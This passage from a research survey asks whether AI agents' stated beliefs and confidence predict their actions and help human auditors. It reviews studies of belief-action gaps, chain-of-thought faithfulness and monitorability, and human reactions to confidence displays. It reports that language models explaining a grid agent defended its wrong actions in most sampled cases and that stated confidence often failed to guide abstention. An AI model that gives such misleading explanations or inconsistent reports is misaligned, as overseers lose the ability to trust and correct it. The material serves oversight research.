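The 4B agent's success rate fell from 79.3% to 65.3% when its belief labels were limited to "confirmed" and "unknown". This suggests that the acting model uses the finer labels, for instance to search a probable location before a merely possible one. The evidence is indirect because Singh and colleagues trained a new agent for each version, and a belief model with two labels may also learn to write different claims. The 3B agent's success rate fell by only 4.5 percentage points.

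The acting model also receives the latest observation, so it could choose an action without using the written belief or summary. The observation can't explain the differences among the versions with a belief or summary, since they all include it. The text must therefore be helping the acting model. But we can't tell from the averages whether a particular claim led to a particular move. When the agent is in front of the object it needs, the observation and the goal may be enough. ABBEL prevents this by giving the acting model the latest observation only through the belief.

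An agent can also win when its training does little to keep its beliefs true. When Singh and colleagues rewarded the belief model only for success, the 3B agent lost just 1.5 points. The 4B agent lost 18.5, but this version removed the diversity and format rewards along with those for tracking and correctness. When they removed only the tracking and correctness rewards, the 4B agent's average fell by 4 points, to 75.3%. It did worse on Quest and the treasure hunt, but its success rate on cooking rose from 69% to 82%.

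These figures count wins, so they don't measure how many of the claims became false. But they show that an engineer can't rely on success in the task to keep an agent's beliefs accurate. The results probably differ from those in Combination Lock because any error about the code can spoil a guess, while an adventurer can be wrong about the contents of a cupboard it never needs to open.

### How accurate are the claims?

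To measure calibration, Singh and colleagues gave each label a probability, from 1 for "confirmed" down to 0 for "unknown", and calculated Brier scores, where lower is better. The average fell from 0.40 at the start of a game to just under 0.28 by step 14. That is still worse than the 0.25 they would have got by assigning every claim a 50% probability, although they describe it as well below this random baseline.

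Part of the problem is that the score treats "unknown" as a probability of 0, as if the agent believed the claim was false, while the prompt defines it as having no evidence. In the first few steps, 68% of "unknown" claims were true, and each of these received the maximum penalty of 1. The penalty would have been 0.25 if "unknown" had counted as 0.5. The labels may therefore be more informative than the score suggests. They were reliable at the top of the scale, where at least 95% of "confirmed" claims and 91% of "almost certain" ones were true.

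The improvement during a game probably comes from the agent seeing more of the world, not from labelling unseen things better. The share of "confirmed" claims rose from 21% to 52%. If 95% of those were true throughout, the average Brier score of the other claims would have been about 0.49 at the start and 0.53 at step 14. An auditor could trust "confirmed", but would learn much less from the less certain labels.

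All of these figures also depend on a language model, Qwen3-30B, which labeled claims as true or false and also assigned the tracking and correctness rewards during training. If it tends to label a certain kind of false claim as true, the belief model could have learned to write such claims, and the evaluation would have counted them as true. A text adventure keeps an exact record of its state, so a program could check at least some of the claims without a language model.

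### Stated probabilities and choices

Most language model agents have no such bottleneck. Researchers can still ask a model for a probability, give it a decision that depends on that probability, and check whether its choice is consistent with the probability it stated.

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared the stated probabilities and decisions of four models, including two versions of GPT-5, on four medical tasks. Each model stated the probability that a patient had a condition in one conversation, and chose to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer in another. The researchers made no assumption about how bad the model considered each kind of mistake, so they could not say which choice was right for a given probability. They tested two weaker requirements instead.

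A model's choice should reveal nothing about the patient that its stated probability leaves out. Suppose a model states a 30% chance of illness for each of a hundred patients and diagnoses twenty of them as ill. If those twenty turn out to be ill more often than the other eighty, the model's choices reflected information that its 30% left out. All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, but the missing information was often minor. Using the choice along with the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout and about 5 or 6% for the other models.

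The model should also become more likely to choose a diagnosis as its stated probability rises. This clearly held in 9 of the 16 combinations and was clearly violated in only one, Llama on childhood fever.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) used a larger set of questions. (Wilder also worked on the medical study.) For each of 500 cases, they asked a model for 16 separate responses, including a numerical probability and 13 decisions. The cases involved screening for kidney disease, spotting the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments.

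Some of the decisions were the same problem in different words. A model might be told to act if the probability was above one third, or that missing a case was twice as costly as a false alarm, or that it could take a bet that gained two points if the event happened and lost one if it didn't. With a probability p, the bet is worth taking when

$$2p - (1 - p) > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \tfrac{1}{3}$$

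so a model that simply maximises its expected score should make the same choice every time.

Smolin and Wilder then tested whether a single number for each case, inferred from some of the responses, could predict the rest, and for the most capable models it could. The probability a model stated in answer to one question gave over 90% of the predictive performance that all its other responses gave together. Weaker models were less consistent, and their answers depended more on the wording. For example, they often needed a higher probability to act when the decision was described as a bet.

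This is the strongest evidence that a stated probability can help an observer, such as an auditor, predict what a model will do. But the model gave each response in a separate conversation, so the number it stated can't have caused its decisions, and changing the number would not change them. The number and the decisions presumably came from the same assessment of the case.

A stated probability may not describe the assessment behind a particular decision. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and asked for probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a given case depended on which reasoning the model had written. Decisions were also usually easier to predict from a probability stated after the same reasoning. An auditor should therefore take the stated belief from the run in which the agent acted rather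 than ask a fresh copy of the model later.

### Answering or abstaining

Agents seem to do worse when deciding whether to trust their own answers. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) penalized models between 0.1 and 100 points for wrong answers and let them abstain. If a right answer earns one point and abstaining earns nothing, a model should answer only when its confidence exceeds λ/(1 + λ), where λ is the penalty. This threshold is 9% for a penalty of 0.1 and 99% for a penalty of 100, so a model that is 90% confident should answer in the first case and abstain in the second.

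Neither the models' confidence nor their rate of abstention changed significantly with the penalty. Confidence should stay stable, since a penalty doesn't change how likely an answer is to be right. But the models should have abstained more often as the penalty rose. When it was high, they lost far more than they would have by following a simple rule based on their own stated confidence.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) adapts an experiment in which rodents made a choice and then decided whether to wait for a reward. A model answers a question, reports its confidence, and later either gives the answer to an imaginary user or says that it doesn't know. The reported confidence was more closely related to that later decision than to whether the answer was right. Such confidence would help an auditor predict the agent's behaviour but would be a poor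 guide to whether its answers are right.

The two findings are compatible. A model may tend to give the answers it is more confident in, yet not require more confidence before answering when the penalty for mistakes increases. The results also fit the tiger problem, where an observer needed to know the payoffs as well as the belief to predict the action. With these models, an observer also needs to know whether the agent takes the payoffs into account.

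Developers can train models to make their statements and choices agree. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) asks a model for a probability without mentioning actions or payoffs, then compares it with the model's choices in equivalent decisions about insurance, bets and contracts. For instance, if insurance costs 100 and pays out 500, the threshold for buying it is a probability of 20%. Pres and colleagues point out that such training can change either a model's description of itself to fit its behaviour or its behaviour to fit the description. An auditor who wants an honest account of an existing agent needs the description to change. Changing the behaviour could make the agent safer if the description was a good one, but it produces a different agent.

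### Walking into a wall

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for disagreements between an agent's stated beliefs and its actions during a multi-step task. The agent, the open model gpt-oss-20b, has to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small grid. It can see the whole grid at every step. The researchers asked it separate questions about its surroundings, such as whether the square to its left was a wall.

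Okcu and colleagues closely examined three decisions in which the agent tried to walk into a blocked square. Each time, the agent correctly reported that the square was blocked. Three cases can't show how common the problem is, and these came from a set chosen to study failures. The researchers note that a separate question may also bring out information that the agent didn't use when it chose its move.

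They also tracked when the agent changed its mind. They interrupted its written reasoning at many points and made it choose a move immediately. In one set of decisions, the preferred move changed 682 times. They compared each change with the agent's answers to six questions about nearby walls, the key and the door. At least one answer changed from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, in only 14 cases (2.1%). Of 161 switches from a best move to a worse one, 66 happened while all six answers stayed correct.

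Beliefs may explain more than 2.1% of the agent's changes of mind. The agent could see the grid, so much of its reasoning was probably about the route, and it could get the route wrong while being right about every wall around it. The measure also ignores changes in confidence that leave the answer the same. The reports helped somewhat to predict when the agent was about to switch to a worse move. Adding them to other information about its behaviour raised a measure of precision from 0.27 to 0.33.

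An auditor can't assume that an agent with accurate beliefs about its surroundings will act sensibly. An auditor checking this agent's beliefs would have seen nothing wrong just before many of its mistakes. In the T-maze, an auditor could also inspect the scores of the plans, but a language model agent doesn't keep a table of such scores.

### The reasoning in between

The closest substitute for that table is the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Turpin and colleagues warned in 2023 that this reasoning may not describe what actually produced the answer, which researchers call a lack of faithfulness. The concern remains with more capable models, and in September 2026 OpenAI reported reduced monitorability in GPT-6 Astra.

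Okcu and colleagues found that in a typical grid-world decision, the agent's preferred move stopped changing about halfway through its reasoning text. In 753 decisions, they could also identify the sentence in which the agent committed to a move. Its preference had almost always settled before that sentence, typically by about 520 tokens, so the sentence is not a reliable sign of when the agent decided.

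Although the agent had often in effect decided before it wrote the later reasoning, the text still influenced its choice. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the agent's second choice was correct, the agent always switched to that choice if the probability of its eventual move was below 70% at that point. Even when that probability was 95% or more, the agent switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move only 9.6% of the time.

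The added sentence named a move, however, so the agent may have been following an instruction rather than acting on a belief. Another experiment comes closer to testing whether it acts on beliefs. The researchers showed the agent one situation but gave it the beginning of the reasoning it had produced in another. On average, it gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that went with the borrowed reasoning, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally chosen in the situation shown. Some of the borrowed passages covered just the first tenth of the reasoning, and most runs had not mentioned a possible move by that point. This hints that a mistaken description of the grid can by itself change the agent's move, although the passages may also have contained the beginnings of a plan.

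A cleaner test would change one belief and nothing else. In Agent-BRACE, for example, a researcher could take a trained agent that is about to look for a key, change "the key is almost certainly in the kitchen" to "the key is almost certainly in the cellar", and see where it goes. Changing only the label, from "almost certain" to "doubtful", would show whether the agent uses its stated uncertainty as well as the claim. The researcher would also need to edit claims that don't matter to the task, because an agent that changes course after any edit may just be reacting to unfamiliar text.

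## Do people understand an agent better when they see its beliefs and uncertainty?

Few people who supervise an agent will read its posterior. The German grid agent's belief consists of three estimates and a table of variances and covariances, and it changes with every reading. An operator is more likely to see a chart, a percentage or a sentence based on those numbers. Even if the agent's belief is accurate and guides its actions, the operator may draw the wrong conclusion from the display, so the display needs its own test with people.

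### What to measure

A good test gives people a task they can get right or wrong, such as predicting the agent's next action, finding its mistakes, or deciding when to follow its advice. In the tiger problem, someone who understands the display should predict that the agent will listen again when its belief is 0.85. Researchers call it overreliance when people accept wrong advice and underreliance when they reject right advice. A display that makes people more suspicious of all advice reduces overreliance but increases underreliance.

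People are often poor at working out what an agent is doing from its behaviour alone. In an experiment in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (2024), people watched an agent move and guessed which of two goals it was trying to reach. They were right 59% of the time, slightly better than chance. They weren't shown the agent's beliefs, and seeing them might have helped.

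Many studies also ask people how much they trust a system or how well they understand it, but these ratings can be misleading. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave people medical questions and answers from a fictional AI search engine. People who saw the answers without any expression of doubt rated their understanding of the system, including when it might be wrong, at about 4 out of 5. But when the AI was wrong, only 33% of their own answers were right, compared with 65% for people who had no AI.

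### When a language model explains the agent

Raval and colleagues used the grid agent to test whether a language model could explain an agent's beliefs to people. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and a Gemini model the agent's previous and current estimates, the latest reading, the forecast, and whether the agent had raised, lowered or held generation. Each model then wrote one sentence explaining the action.

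The researchers chose 20 cases per model in which the agent had moved generation in the wrong direction. They counted an action as wrong if demand then moved the other way and the agent's own planner had scored an action in the opposite direction as better. GPT-4o and Claude each defended the action in 16 of the 20 cases, and Gemini in 19. With so few cases, the difference between the models could easily be due to chance.

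The models typically described the wrong action as a way to save money, smooth demand or follow the forecast. The figures they quoted were correct, so an operator who compared them with the agent's data would have found no error. The models also wrote 30 explanations while the agent was receiving corrupted readings, and none mentioned anything unusual.

The audit has several weaknesses, most of which Raval and colleagues acknowledge:

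- The prompt asked why the agent chose the action, which presumes that it had a good reason. It also told the models to focus on practical implications and "not the math".
- The models never saw the planner's scores, so they couldn't have known that the planner preferred another action.
- The researchers wrote down their exact definition of a wrong action after the experiment, and their records don't show how they picked the 20 cases.
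- GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus date from 2024, and newer models may do better.
- Explanations were mediocre even under normal conditions, with combined quality scores of 66% for GPT-4o and 78% for Claude. Some of the failures may therefore have nothing to do with the wrong actions.

Raval and colleagues suggest asking the model whether the action is justified, or making it compare the action with the alternative the planner ranked higher. They tested neither remedy. Their study also included no operators, so we don't know how many people would have believed the explanations.

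The researchers could identify these bad explanations partly because the agent computes a score for each action. A simple program without a language model could use the same scores to display "the planner preferred to lower generation" to the operator. An explicit model makes such a check possible, but it helps the operator only if the display includes it.

### Pictures of what the agent expected

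Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) report a more encouraging result in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*. They asked 70 people to work out why a simulated robot had failed to make coffee. The robot was a DreamerV3 agent, whose latent variables have no labels, so the researchers turned its expectations into pictures.

To do this, they trained a second world model that predicts the earlier state from the later one and the action between them. When the robot does the wrong thing, this reverse model takes the action the robot should have taken and its result, and generates the surroundings in which the robot would have been expected to take that action.

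The recipes included ingredients such as lava, so that participants couldn't rely on what they knew about coffee. In each of four scenarios, the researchers had removed, moved or blocked an object. All participants watched a video of the robot and saw four snapshots from it. For 37 participants, each snapshot came with a picture of what the robot had expected. The other 33 didn't see these pictures. All participants then chose one of four objects and one of four things that might have happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

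| What the researchers changed | Correct with pictures (%) | Correct without pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the robot didn't need | 27 | 3 |
| Moved an object it needed | 86 | 33 |
| Blocked an object it needed | 62 | 27 |
| Removed an object it needed | 84 | 42 |
| All four scenarios | 65 | 27 |

The pictures more than doubled the share of correct answers. People who saw them spent about as long on each scenario as people who didn't (3.6 minutes compared with 3.7) and found the task less demanding.

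This is good evidence that people can use an agent's expectations to diagnose its failures. But the researchers deliberately trained the agent in a fixed layout so that it would fail when something changed. A picture of what it expected would therefore mostly show the original layout, and participants could find the problem by comparing that picture with an image of the changed layout. An ordinary snapshot of the original layout might have worked just as well, but no group received one. The pictures also didn't show how sure the agent was.

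Participants who saw the pictures also reported more trust in the system, even though the robot failed in every scenario they watched. They may have meant that they trusted the explanations. If they meant that they trusted the robot, the pictures improved their diagnosis but misled them about the robot's reliability.

### Doubt expressed in words

Kim and colleagues studied whether people rely less on an AI when it expresses doubt. In their experiment, 404 people each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use the web. The AI answered four of the questions correctly and four incorrectly. In two groups, half the AI's answers began with an expression of doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but...").

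| Group | People | Agreed with the AI's answer (%) | Answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 114 | 58.4 | 74.2 |
| AI without expressions of doubt | 104 | 80.9 | 63.9 |
| AI with impersonal doubt | 94 | 77.6 | 67.9 |
| AI with first-person doubt | 92 | 74.8 | 72.8 |

When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less and their accuracy rose by about nine percentage points. Impersonal expressions of doubt had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. People with no AI still had the highest accuracy. They never saw the AI's answers but gave the same ones 58.4% of the time. About 93% of their answers drew on web searches they did themselves, compared with 19% in the group whose AI never expressed doubt.

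The researchers chose at random which answers would express doubt, so the doubt carried no information about which answers were wrong. It seems to have helped by making people more careful. On questions the AI got wrong, people in the first-person group answered 52% correctly when it expressed doubt and 44% when it did not. The group that never saw any doubt answered 33% of such questions correctly.

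This extra care also made people less accurate when the AI was right. First-person doubt lowered their accuracy from 92% to 89%, and impersonal doubt from 95% to 83%. If these effects stayed the same for a better AI, first-person doubt placed at random would stop helping once the AI was right about 74% of the time, and impersonal doubt at about 57%. These are rough calculations from an exploratory analysis, but they show why a result from an AI that is wrong half the time may not apply to a more accurate one. To help people, a more accurate agent has to express doubt mainly when it is likely to be wrong.

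### Matching the words to the model's confidence

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) examined how people judge a model's answers when the wording matches the model's confidence. Each of the 301 participants saw answers by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o to 40 questions, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers also measured each model's confidence from its token probabilities, which participants did not see.

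The models' own confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations did only slightly better than chance, at 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal activity therefore contained useful information about their accuracy that readers did not get from their explanations.

Longer explanations made people more confident without making them better judges. AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure", a difference that could be due to chance. Any system that turns an agent's beliefs into a fluent paragraph may therefore make the operator more confident just because there is more to read.

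In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied the wording of the explanations between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure", regardless of the model's actual confidence. They then kept only the ratings for which the wording happened to match that confidence. Among these ratings, people's estimates were closer to the model's real accuracy and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. No participant used a system that consistently matched its words to its confidence, so the result is a simulation.

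However, people's own answers did not become more accurate. Participants answering multiple-choice questions chose the model's answer 82% of the time. On the questions where they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know a better one.

Kim and colleagues' participants, by contrast, could search the web. An uncertainty display seems most useful when the person can check the facts another way or choose a safer action. A grid operator who learns that the agent is unsure about demand can check another meter. Without another meter, the operator might understand the agent perfectly and still make no better decision.

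### What does "85% confident" mean?

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users about confidence displays and found that they interpreted the same figure in several ways. Some took a percentage to be the probability that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several people switched between interpretations during the interview.

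The researchers then showed 5,151 American adults one chatbot answer each, about gardening, physics or medication. Some answers were wrong, such as advice to water a snake plant every day. Most participants also saw high or low confidence expressed as a label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a sentence about whether sources agreed. The confidence shown did not depend on whether the answer was right.

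On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers at 3.77 when the displayed confidence was high and 3.62 when it was low. They also rated right answers at 3.77 and wrong answers at 3.62, so the displayed confidence affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was right, and neither had much effect. There was no clear sign that percentages worked differently from words, although people who read 85% and 30% as probabilities should have rated those answers very differently.

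Percentages led to the lowest initial trust, even though most of the eight interviewees had said they preferred them. Lower trust may be reasonable when many answers are wrong. The experiment measured only impressions of a single answer, so it can't show whether people would have relied on the chatbot more appropriately.

Words have problems of their own. Warren and colleagues cite earlier research that found large differences between individuals in what they understand by "very confident". Small changes in wording matter too. Zhou and colleagues, in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), measured how often people relied on answers that began with different phrases:

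| Phrase | People relied on the answer (%) |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4 |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52 |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68 |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84 |
| "I am certain it's" | 96 |

Reliance on the three middle phrases ranged from 52% to 84%, so they are not interchangeable. About half of readers relied on the answer when it came with "I'm pretty sure."

Agent-BRACE's labels could cause the same trouble. Suppose the tiger agent has time for only one more decision and reports that the tiger is "almost certainly" on the left. It should open the right-hand door only if the probability that the tiger is there, on the left, is above 90%. Two careful operators who know the payoffs could still disagree. One who takes "almost certainly" to mean 95% would let the agent open the door, while one who takes it to mean 85% would stop it.

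People also have different ideas about why a system expresses doubt. In Kim and colleagues' study, most participants who saw such expressions thought the AI had been unable to find or understand the answer. A few thought it was trying to seem human, or to avoid blame if it was wrong. Someone who thinks the doubt is only a legal precaution has little reason to check the answer.

Warren and colleagues suggest explaining what a confidence score represents and how the system calculates it. This should be easier for an agent with named states than for a chatbot, because the agent's designer can say that 0.85 is the probability that the tiger is on the left.

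### The missing comparison

*My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (2023) is the closest test of an agent with an explicit belief. Participants worked with a robot that used a POMDP to form beliefs from its sensors and then recommended what to do at each of eight locations. They completed three of these missions with the same robot. Some robots always assessed the location correctly, while others had a faulty camera. The robots stated how confident they were, reported what two or three of their sensors had detected, or gave no explanation.

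People who worked with a faulty robot made better decisions when its explanations were better. This suggests that information about an agent's beliefs and evidence can help people decide when to ignore the agent. But every robot in the study had a belief state, so the experiment compared explanations rather than kinds of agent.

No published experiment seems to have compared how well people understand an agent with explicit beliefs and an equally capable agent without them. The agents need to be equally capable because ability affects the results. In the robot study, the robot's ability changed how much people trusted it and how often they followed its recommendations.

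The tiger problem is a simple way to make this comparison because a small diagram can reproduce the belief-based policy exactly. Researchers could show one group the agent's belief, another its current position in the diagram, and a third only its actions, and ask each group to predict what the agent will do next. The researchers could then make the agent's hearing less accurate and see which group notices first.

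In a problem this small, people might well understand the agent better from the diagram. The researchers would also need a task in which the equivalent diagram is too large to follow, because a readable belief should have the greatest advantage there.
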